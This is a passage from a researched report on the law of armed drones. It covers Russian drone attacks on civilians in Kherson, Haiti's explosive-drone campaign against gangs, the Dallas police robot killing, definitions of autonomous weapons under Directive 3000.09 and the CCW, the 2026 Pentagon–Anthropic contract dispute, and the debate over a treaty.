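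An FPV drone is poorly suited to accepting a surrender, because it cannot guard a prisoner and its battery may last only a few more minutes. The US defence department's law of war manual says that a surrender counts only if the other side can feasibly accept it, which a pilot might cite as a reason to continue the attack. Additional Protocol I contains no such condition, and it requires troops who capture an enemy in unusual conditions and cannot evacuate him to release him. Under the protocol, a pilot who recognises a surrender therefore has to break off the attack, even if the soldier may later return to his unit. Recognising a surrender is the harder problem, because raised hands may appear on the screen for only a second before impact.

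Both armies have published videos of drones dropping grenades on soldiers lying on the ground. Wounded soldiers are still lawful targets if they are shooting or trying to get away, but not if they cannot move. A short clip often leaves out what happened just before the attack, so it may not show whether the soldier the drone killed was a lawful target.

### Do cameras protect civilians?

Supporters of armed drones argue that the camera makes attacks more discriminating. A mortar crew may never see the people under its shells, whereas a drone pilot can watch a target almost until impact and turn away if a child appears. A drone's explosive is also usually smaller than an artillery shell. These are good reasons to think a careful crew can spare civilians, but the camera's view is narrow, the picture often breaks up near the ground, and even a clear view protects civilians only if the pilot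 wants to spare them.

The camera also produces evidence. To convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor has to prove intent, and a gunner can say that the shell missed its real target. That excuse is much weaker for a drone pilot who followed a person on a screen. JURIST's *Russia drone attacks against civilians violate international law, rights group says* (2025) reports that Belkis Wille of Human Rights Watch said the drones' cameras leave little doubt that the operators intend to harm civilians.

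Kherson is a city in southern Ukraine that faces Russian positions across the Dnipro river. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) opens with Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two who was cycling to an appointment there in September 2024. A drone took off from a roof and followed her for nearly 300 metres, which gave its operator ample time to see a woman on a bicycle. It then dropped a munition that injured her in the neck, leg and rib.

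Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 deliberate attacks on civilians and civilian objects between June and December 2024. Its researchers interviewed 59 people, 36 of them survivors or witnesses, and analysed 83 videos that channels linked to the Russian military had posted on Telegram, according to EA WorldView. In eight cases they matched a video to witnesses' accounts, and the footage showed that the operator knew what kind of target the drone was attacking. The city council counted at least 30 civilians killed and 483 injured by drones from May to mid-December.

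The New Times reports that Russian forces used drones to drop anti-personnel mines, which left a longer-lasting danger, and to attack populated areas with incendiary weapons. Protocol III to the CCW, which binds Russia, forbids dropping incendiary weapons from the air on a military target among a concentration of civilians. The investigators identified drones from the Chinese companies DJI and Autel and from the Russian organisation Sudoplatov. Both Chinese companies acknowledged reports that Russian forces use their products in combat and said this violates company policy.

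In May 2025, the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian forces had committed the war crime of attacking civilians and the crime against humanity of murder. A crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, carried out under a policy. UN Geneva (2025) lists attacks in Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 km of the river. According to the Kyiv Independent, the commission drew on more than 300 videos, over 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews. JURIST's *UN investigators* puts the death toll at roughly 150 civilians over the previous year.

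By October 2025 the commission had found the same pattern across about 300 km in the Kherson, Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions. Euromaidan Press' *Intention to kill* describes attacks on homes and first responders. The Washington Examiner's *UN report accuses Russia of crimes against humanity in Kherson drone strikes* reported the commission's conclusion that Russia was using the drones as part of a coordinated policy to drive civilians out. The commission added forcible transfer to the crimes it had found. Some of the Telegram posts told residents to leave, but staying after such a warning does not make someone a lawful target.

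Russia has said little publicly about these findings. Moscow did not comment on the 2025 reports, according to GIPI's *Wildlife Watch*, an advocacy article on the attacks. Russian officials routinely deny that their forces target civilians, but a general denial does not explain a video of a drone following a cyclist.

The attacks in Kherson show that cameras do not protect civilians from operators who want to kill them. How often crews use their cameras to avoid a mistake is unknown, because nobody publishes videos of the attacks they called off. The 45 cases also cannot be used to calculate the share of Russian drone attacks that hit civilians. A video can prove that an attack was deliberate, but a prosecutor still has to find out who flew the drone and who gave the order.

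Short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in Ukraine in October 2026, accounting for 19 per cent of all civilian casualties, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Long-range missiles and drones accounted for 55 per cent. In the Kherson region, the toll from all weapons fell to 6 killed and 105 injured, which the mission partly links to a temporary ceasefire around Oleshky. Across the country, civilian casualties from January to October were 63 per cent higher than in the same months of 2025.

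There is much less evidence about Ukrainian attacks. The mission verified 12 civilians killed and 18 injured by all weapons in occupied territory in October 2026. Russian authorities announced at least 90 deaths there and 59 in Russia, but the mission could not verify most of these because it had no access. In an earlier UN count, which covered only casualties from short-range drones up to April 2025, about 11 per cent were in occupied territory. The Commission of Inquiry also examined Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians, but it reached no conclusion because it could not enter the territory, feared for the safety of witnesses and received no answers from Russia. The available findings therefore establish a Russian campaign against civilians but do not rule out unlawful attacks by Ukrainian crews.

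### Haiti's drones against gangs

Outside armed conflict, the law-enforcement standard applies, so a person's membership of an enemy group does not justify killing him. Under the UN's 1990 principles on police use of firearms, officers may shoot to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and must normally give a warning first. Explosives make this standard harder to meet. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), a case about an air attack on fighters in a Chechen village, the European Court of Human Rights held that dropping heavy bombs on a populated area was incompatible with the care expected of law enforcement.

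Since 1 March 2025, Haiti's government has used explosive drones against criminal gangs, which control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) reports that a task force under Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé carries out the attacks with some Haitian police and nearly 200 foreign contractors from Vectus Global. Erik Prince, a former US Navy SEAL who founded the security company Blackwater, runs Vectus. Newsday reported that the task force operates outside the control of the national police.

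The last full count of drone deaths in Haiti, by Human Rights Watch, ends in January 2026 and lists at least 1,243 people killed in about 140 operations. bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026) adds that 738 were injured. Human Rights Watch believed that 43 adults and 17 children among the dead were not gang members. Il Post calculates an average of almost nine deaths per drone and notes that an FPV drone in Ukraine usually kills one person. Some Haitian operations used more than one drone, so the actual average per drone is lower, but the difference is still consistent with attacks in crowded neighbourhoods.

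The attack known to have killed the most children took place in the Simon Pelé district on 20 September 2025. RNDDH's *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), an investigation by a Haitian human-rights group, describes two drones sent to the birthday party of a gang leader known as Djouma, where his gang was handing out gifts to children. Peoples Dispatch's *Over 1200 killed in drone strikes in Haiti* (2026) quotes Human Rights Watch's finding that the attack killed ten people who did not belong to the gang, nine of them children aged 3 to 12.

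The UN office in Haiti, BINUH, publishes quarterly figures on drone victims with no known links to gangs. The table uses figures from the UN's *Quarterly Report on the human rights situation in Haiti* (2026), BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) and the bulletin that followed it, and, for the latest quarter, Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026).

| Period | Drone victims without known gang links, killed or injured |
|---|---|
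| October–December 2025 | at least 32, including two children; some were victims of helicopter fire |
| January–March 2026 | 69, including five children |
| April–June 2026 | 9, including six children |
| July–September 2026 | at least 14, including two children killed |

The fall after March may reflect fewer attacks rather than more careful crews. Il Post reports that attacks have slowed because gangs left some of the central districts that the drones hit most often. Security operations of all kinds still killed at least 514 people and injured 235 between July and September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN documents 4,595 deaths from armed violence in Haiti* (2026). BINUH found that more than 16 per cent of the victims of these operations had no ties to a gang, which would be about 120 people.

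The government's main defence is necessity. Fritz Alphonse Jean, then head of Haiti's governing transitional council, said in July 2025 that the police were badly equipped and that the state had no other way to stop the gangs' advance, according to HaitiLibre (2025). He also claimed, two months before the attack in Simon Pelé, that the drones had caused no collateral damage. An unnamed official quoted in canada-haiti.ca's *Haiti turns to weaponized drones in fight against gangs* said that Haiti is "at war" and that the gangs would have taken Pétion-Ville, a wealthy suburb, without the drones. The prime minister still presents the killings as victories. He announced "One less gang leader" after a drone killed Mathias Saintil in November 2026, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Haitian gang leader killed as security forces intensify operations* (2026).

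Some evidence suggests that the campaign has helped. BINUH credits security operations in general with limiting the gangs' expansion in the centre of the capital. A clergyman who has long lived in Haiti told Il Post that drones had helped police take a strategic checkpoint near Kenscoff, a rural area where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August. But he doubted that the security forces had enough people to hold what they had taken. Gangs pushed out of the Bel Air and La Saline districts by earlier operations have already begun to return.

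The UN objects to the drone and helicopter attacks in Haiti on legal grounds as well as over the number of civilian deaths. In February 2026 its human rights office said that some or even most of the attacks could be described as targeted killings, because the attackers appeared to have chosen particular people in advance. The office found no sign of a judicial investigation, according to UNOG's *Haiti UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach*, and held Haiti responsible for its contractors' actions. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called the lethal force against gangs unnecessary and disproportionate, The Republic reported. In November 2026 his office again urged security forces in Haiti to use lethal force only as a last resort, according to Ensegundos.do's *ONU insta a las fuerzas en Haití a usar la fuerza letal* (2026).

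Whether the attacks are lawful therefore depends largely on whether Haiti is in an armed conflict. Human Rights Watch counted about 95 per cent of the dead as suspected gang members. In a war against an organised armed group, that share would support the claim that crews were choosing lawful targets. Under the law-enforcement standard, it would do little to show that the attacks were lawful, because police would still need to show that each person they meant to kill posed an imminent threat to life. In videos of the attacks, Human Rights Watch saw people who did not appear to pose such a threat.

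The violence in Haiti is intense enough to make the government's claim of an armed conflict plausible. The gangs hold territory, and many belong to a coalition, Viv Ansanm, that has mounted joint attacks. DroneXL's *Haiti drone strikes target gang leaders* (2025) nevertheless concludes that the situation falls short of an armed conflict, partly because the gangs lack a clear chain of command. It also quotes a Canadian federal police spokeswoman, who said the drone strikes violated Haitian criminal law and human-rights law. Canada had given Haiti drones on condition that nobody used them to kill.

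The government calls the gangs terrorists, but that does not change the test for an armed conflict. The Simon Pelé attack would be very hard to defend even under the law of war. If Djouma commanded fighters in an armed conflict, he was probably a lawful target, but a crew watching him through a camera should have seen the children and waited.

A growing number of forces are using explosive drones in Haiti. El Salvador sent more than 2,000 troops to Haiti after four of its aviation technicians went missing there, according to ABC News' *Haiti's prime minister Fils-Aimé speaks out* (2026). Il Post reports that the troops brought explosive drones and that three Salvadoran soldiers died while handling one. The UN-authorised Gang Suppression Force says it uses drones only for reconnaissance.

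### The Dallas robot and bans on armed civilian drones

Police in the United States have deliberately killed a man with a remote-controlled explosive at least once. On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an army veteran, shot dead five police officers in Dallas and then took cover in a college building. During hours of negotiation, he said he wanted to kill more officers and had planted bombs. Police then used a bomb-disposal robot to carry an explosive close to him and detonated the explosive. The robot moved on the ground and officers controlled it throughout, so it was neither a drone nor an autonomous weapon.

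The Dallas killing fits the law-enforcement standard much better than most of the attacks in Haiti. Johnson had just killed five people, was still armed and was threatening to kill again, and no bystanders were beside him. The police chief, David Brown, said any other option would have put officers in grave danger. Critics answered that Johnson was trapped, so the police could have kept waiting or tried to incapacitate him. They disagreed about whether a cornered gunman is an imminent threat when nobody has to approach him. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018. American courts ask whether an officer's force was objectively reasonable, a looser standard than the international requirement that killing be strictly unavoidable.

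American cities have been reluctant to make killing with robots a regular police method. In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to allow it in extreme situations, but reversed its decision a week later after public protests.

Federal law also forbids flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without permission from the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace. The ban, in Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, and it stayed in place when Congress renewed the FAA's powers in 2024. It has no general exception for police, so a department that wanted to repeat the Dallas operation with an armed drone would need the FAA's permission. The usual limits on police force would still apply.

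Other laws are narrower. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but did not ban less lethal ones, such as tear gas. European Union rules for everyday drone flights, which need no individual permission, forbid carrying dangerous goods or dropping anything. Such rules give the authorities a reason to stop an armed drone before it hurts anyone, but they are unlikely to deter someone already planning a murder.

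### One strike under both standards

Suppose a drone crew is watching a man walk down a street with a rifle. Three bystanders are so close to him that the drone's explosion would probably kill them too.

In an armed conflict, the drone's crew must first establish who the man with the rifle is. If they have followed him from an enemy position and seen him fight, they may treat him as a fighter. If he might be a shopkeeper guarding his property, they must treat him as a civilian. Killing three civilians to kill one ordinary rifleman would almost certainly be excessive. A commander could lawfully accept more risk to civilians if the man were about to set off a bomb under a convoy, though lawyers would disagree about how much more. If he is likely to turn into an empty lane within two minutes, the crew has to wait. Once he is alone, they may kill him without warning, even if he isn't threatening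 anyone at that moment. They must break off the attack if he drops the rifle and raises his hands.

Now suppose the country is at peace and the man is a gang member wanted for murder. A drone attack would be unlawful even in the empty lane, because a man walking with a rifle is not yet an imminent threat to anyone's life. Police could instead follow him, close off the street and order him to put the weapon down.

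If a gunman aims at bystanders, the police may use lethal force to save them, but an explosive drone that would kill the same people is the wrong weapon. An officer with a rifle could stop him at less risk. The drone could be lawful if he were shooting at people from a rooftop with nobody near him, no officer could reach or shoot him, and more people were likely to die during any delay. The state would then have to investigate the killing, even if everyone agreed that it had saved lives.

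## Which armed drones count as autonomous weapons, and what rules apply to them now?

Under most official definitions, a drone is an autonomous weapon if it can choose its own target after launch. A drone that a pilot steers, or that only follows a target somebody has marked, does not qualify. The law of war applies to all these drones. The label matters because the United States requires extra approvals for many autonomous weapons, and any future treaty would cover only the weapons that fit its definition. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the rules beyond the ordinary law of war are national policies, which governments can change on their own.

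### Three definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. A second definition comes from the group of government experts that meets under the CCW, the UN treaty on conventional weapons, which adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL:Talk!, examines the wording. The ICRC published its definition in 2021.

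| Part of the definition | Directive 3000.09 | CCW text, September 2026 | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing defined | a weapon system | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | a weapon system |
| What it does | "can select and engage targets" | is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | "select and apply force to targets" |
| What the person does not do | "further intervention by an operator" | "intervention by a human being operating the system" | "human intervention" |
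| Result | any force, lethal or not | "loss of life" | any force |

The largest difference is in the last row. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, fits the American and ICRC definitions because it finds and attacks a target by itself. Whether it fits the CCW text may depend on whether anyone is in the radar station. It is also unclear whether a weapon that usually wounds people, or destroys empty vehicles, "results in loss of life", as the CCW text puts it. An earlier definition by the group's chair, quoted in *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026), did not contain those words.

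The CCW text also lists identifying a target separately from selecting it. Suppose an officer identifies a formation of ten enemy tanks and sends a drone that picks one of them. The directive calls this drone semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. Under the CCW text, a lawyer could argue that the drone selected the target but did not identify it, so it falls outside the definition. The ICRC describes an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its sensors match something to a general "target profile", so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. An officer who sends a drone at ten tanks in view knows most of this.

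The ICRC's description could even cover a landmine, which explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. The directive expressly excludes mines.

Only the directive's definition includes the word "further". Without it, someone could argue that launching a drone is itself an intervention, and almost no weapon would count as autonomous. The CCW text presumably means intervention after launch, as the ICRC explains for its own definition. Under the directive, a weapon that can attack without an operator's approval is autonomous even if the operator can override it.

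Sari's main concern is the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that a weapon needs to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have been outside the definition, since the battery can fire without it. The chair of the expert group said the new wording has the same meaning. Sari doubts this because the combination of components in a modern network can change from one strike to the next. One sensor may spot a vehicle, a distant computer may classify it, and whichever drone is nearest may attack. If every component that could contribute counts as part of the weapon, states might have to legally review sensors and software that are not weapons by themselves.

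That outcome would suit CSIS, which wants the definition to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. A definition limited to the drone would miss a system in which a central computer selects the target and sends the drone its coordinates. But if the definition covered the whole network, reviewers could struggle to say what counts as part of the weapon.

### Five drones compared

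The table applies the definitions to five drones. It assumes that the last three attack without asking anyone to confirm the target.

| Drone | Directive 3000.09 | CCW text | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by a pilot throughout | not autonomous | not autonomous | not autonomous |
| Locked onto a target the pilot chose | semi-autonomous | not autonomous | not autonomous |
| Searching an area for tanks | autonomous; needs senior approval | autonomous if the strike kills | autonomous |
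| Searching for people | autonomous; needs senior approval | autonomous | autonomous |
| Intercepting other drones | autonomous, but often exempt from senior approval | probably outside, because nobody dies | autonomous |

The second and third drones may carry the same camera and software. The directive distinguishes them by whether a person chose an individual target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, so a drone programmed to attack any T-72 it finds is autonomous. If Ukrainian investigators are right that the drone in Zaporizhzhia was searching for objects such as propane tanks, it was also autonomous under the directive's definition.

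Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case the directive leaves unclear. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for them one by one, they may be attacking the group the commander chose or searching for any tank in the area. The longer the delay, the less anyone can predict from the commander's original decision what the drones will find.

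A drone can also have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets by themselves. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, so the drones are reportedly used as semi-autonomous weapons. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends partly on what an armed force allows a weapon to do. Under the directive, however, a weapon with both kinds of mode must go through the approval process for autonomous weapons unless an exemption applies, even if its crews plan to confirm every target.

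The labels "semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous" are a poor guide to how careful an attack is. A drone still counts as semi-autonomous if a supervisor approves a new target every 3 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check a picture properly. An interceptor that chooses which incoming drone to hit over an empty field is fully autonomous, but it is much less likely to kill a civilian.

### How much control must a person keep?

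Governments mainly use three phrases to describe the human role, and none of them has an agreed definition.

The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The United States told other governments in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and where it is used. The operator must be trained, understand the software's limits, and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. But nobody has to watch the drone all the time, and the most important judgement may come before launch.

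*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft of the expert group's text, includes the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" suggests some continuing ability to limit or stop a drone, whereas a commander can exercise judgement and then launch one that nobody can recall. The draft would also have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, apart from a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures.

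The adopted text is not binding by itself, and states already disagree about what it requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye declared that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not demand constant direct control in every phase. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report does not fully reflect the progress of the talks, but considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

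The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, reports that 42 states, not including Australia, called for this standard in a joint statement in September 2025. On a strict reading, a person has to know what the weapon is about to attack, understand the surroundings and have time to stop it. Some supporters would also accept tight limits on where and how long the weapon searches.

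Suppose a crew wants to send a drone through jamming to spend 20 minutes searching 2 km of road for tanks. Under the American standard, a commander could approve the flight before launch if tests had shown that the software recognises tanks reliably in that terrain and that the drone stops searching on time. The CCW draft's standard would probably allow the flight over a battlefield empty of civilians, but if buses used the road, it might require a working link so that someone could cancel the attack. A strict reading of meaningful human control would rule the flight out, because jamming prevents anyone from checking the target. On a looser reading, the commander could go ahead if recent reconnaissance showed only military vehicles on the road.

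The three standards differ most when there is no communication link between the drone and its operator. When the link works, an operator would satisfy all three by checking each target with enough time and information.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

The directive sets conditions for designing, testing, approving and using weapons with autonomous functions, but it bans no type of weapon. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive does not cover unarmed drones, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator guides manually.

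A drone that searches for tanks would need senior approval twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check the design. They must verify that:

- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over its use;
- it will finish its attack within the time and area they intend, or else stop or ask for further input;
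- its way of choosing targets takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets;
- the developers have a realistic plan for testing it;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The developers then have to test the drone in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and tries to defeat it. For a tank-hunting drone, this could mean decoys, camouflage and jamming. The developers must also show that they can quickly reprogram the software if it behaves in unintended ways.

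Before the drone enters operational use, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief on the panel. The officials look for evidence that the drone works, that operators understand its limits and that the screen clearly shows what it is doing. Lawyers complete a full review, and the military has to monitor the drone for changes that could make it fail. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires both approvals again. For example, a drone approved to hunt tanks in a desert would need new approvals before an army could use it to hunt trucks in a city.

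The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for developers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the aims of the mission, and it leaves minimum standards of reliability to other officials. A panel could therefore insist on testing how often a drone mistakes a bus for a military vehicle, and on a low limit for such mistakes, or it could accept much weaker evidence.

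Several kinds of weapon skip the senior approvals, although they still need testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they target equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
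- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers.

An interceptor drone guarding an airbase would normally qualify for an exemption if an operator can stop it. One that roams over the front line looking for enemy drones might not, because it is not defending anything in particular. The exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the four-legged robot. No exemption lets a weapon select people as targets for lethal force without senior approval.

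The deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior approvals if there is an urgent military need. The military needs the second approval only for operational use, so it can run tests, exercises and experiments before getting it. These provisions matter for small drones because their software may change within weeks, and a slow review would encourage commanders to ask for a waiver.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its review process for autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. Just Security infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and it found no reports of their deployment. But the directive allows officials to approve such weapons, so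 outsiders cannot tell from its text alone whether any have been approved.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, a supplier that makes the Claude models, disagreed over who may forbid the military to use AI in autonomous weapons. On 9 January the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove two limits from its contract. The limits covered fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

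Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and could endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, saying they might one day be important for national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

The Pentagon answered that it did not want to build autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding how the armed forces may use a tool they have bought. It argued that commanders already have to obey the law, and that a supplier should not be able to restrict a lawful operation.

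The two sides' stated positions on autonomous weapons were therefore closer than the quarrel suggested. They disagreed about whether the limit belonged in a contract or should be left to the government. No American law specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the directive permits them with approval, so "any lawful use" could include them. Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place even if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. But a military that depends on a company's consent could lose a tool during a war, and voters can't remove a company's managers.

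On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, a designation that can exclude a firm from military contracts. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, finding they were probably unlawful retaliation. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation, which allowed the Pentagon to keep the company out of its contracts while that case continued.

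OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The company said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This commitment depends on what those rules require, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require human control over every attack.

Large language models such as Claude would probably be used to plan missions or pass a commander's orders to a group of small drones. They do not steer the drones in their final dive, but they could select targets without being on board a weapon.

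### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what a new version would change, so the approval process described here is from the 2023 version.

The memorandum favours faster adoption of AI, but it also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Operators at a base can monitor and correct an interceptor they supervise, but nobody can monitor or correct a one-way drone that has lost its link, unless setting its limits in advance counts as control. The memorandum does not say whether the directive should keep its standard of "appropriate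 levels of human judgment".

It also responds to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The policy includes the principle that no supplier may disable or restrict a military AI system without the government's approval. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) discusses a memorandum that places responsibility for military AI within the chain of command, not with outside regulators. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the result as closer cooperation with AI companies as long as they comply with the Pentagon's demands.

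Analysts disagree about what in the directive needs revising. The 2023 text requires rigorous testing of weapons that contain AI but leaves the detailed methods to other officials, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is too sweeping when it says the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it. Just Security would keep the basic definitions but define "specific target group" more precisely. It also wants the Pentagon to say how the rules apply to AI that plans an operation but doesn't fire a weapon. CSIS would go further and treat that targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

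A later defence secretary can rewrite the Pentagon's policy, but Congress could make the limits more durable by putting them into law. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons as part of the Senate's proposals for the 2027 financial year. These rules and a separate bill from Senator Mark Kelly would bind the Pentagon only if they became law. Even then, their effect would depend on whether they require human approval of each target or only repeat the directive's flexible standard.

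### Policies in other countries

Ukraine requires a person to verify the target, so its drones would be semi-autonomous under the American definition unless they have a mode that skips this check.

**Russia** says existing law is sufficient and opposes a new treaty. In the Geneva talks it has described autonomous weapons as uncrewed equipment "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. Ordnance means munitions, so Russia could argue that one-way drones such as the V2U, which explode on their targets, are munitions and fall outside the category.

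**China** proposed an even narrower definition in 2018. To count, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn beyond its makers' expectations. A drone that hunts tanks but can be aborted would not qualify. China can therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons, as it defines them, and still develop most of the drones that other states want to restrict.

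**The United Kingdom's** defence ministry combines two of the competing phrases, promising "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove. Britain rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Depending on the situation, a commander might meet the policy by setting a narrow search area before launch. NATO's principles for military AI, which apply alongside national policies, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, so each member also decides what human involvement is enough.

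## Should a treaty ban or restrict drones that choose their own targets?

The leading proposal for a treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the others. The case for it is good, because the decision to kill a person often depends on things that software cannot yet judge reliably, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. But nobody has a dependable way to verify compliance, and several of the strongest military powers oppose binding rules. In November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave themselves two years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

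### What each side wants

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the ICRC proposes a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. It would limit all other autonomous weapons to certain types of target and situation, and restrict the area, duration and scale of their use. An army could then send a drone to hunt tanks for 20 minutes on a road that no civilians use, but not to hunt the infantry walking beside the tanks.

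In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots demands the same ban on weapons that target people. It criticises governments for leaving this issue out of the CCW expert group's text. It also worries that they now talk mostly about compliance with existing law and too little about meaningful human control.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that CCW members start negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Estimates of international support differ because they measure support for different things. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument in principle, while Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 support quick, binding rules. Automated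 Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 that are willing to start negotiating from the expert group's text.

The United States prefers voluntary guidelines. It argues that the law of war already covers these weapons, and that a ban could block technology that would make strikes more accurate. Russia holds that existing law is sufficient. Deliberately attacking civilians is already a crime, however the attacker guides the weapon. Supporters of a treaty accept this but want more specific limits set before launch, because existing law does not specify how large an area a drone may search or for how long.

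Some soldiers and scholars oppose a ban because they expect autonomy to save civilians. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than frightened or angry soldiers, and he supports a moratorium until they can. Michael Schmitt, a law professor and former US Air Force lawyer, argued in 2013 that banning the whole class would be a mistake because some autonomous weapons could comply with the law in simple surroundings, such as a remote desert.

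### Can software tell who may be killed?

Software can recognise a tank by its shape or a radar station by its signal. But whether a soldier may lawfully kill someone often depends on what that person is doing. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard his animals, and a fighter may leave his rifle behind when he goes to plant a mine. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, argues that programmers cannot translate "civilian" into code. The law defines civilians mainly as people who are not members of the fighting forces.

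Surrender may be even harder to recognise. Soldiers may raise their hands, wave a cloth, drop their weapons or be too badly wounded to move. A drone that spared everyone with raised hands would be easy to fool, since soldiers could pick up their rifles again once it had gone. Human pilots face the same difficulty, but they can consider what happened a minute earlier or ask someone else.

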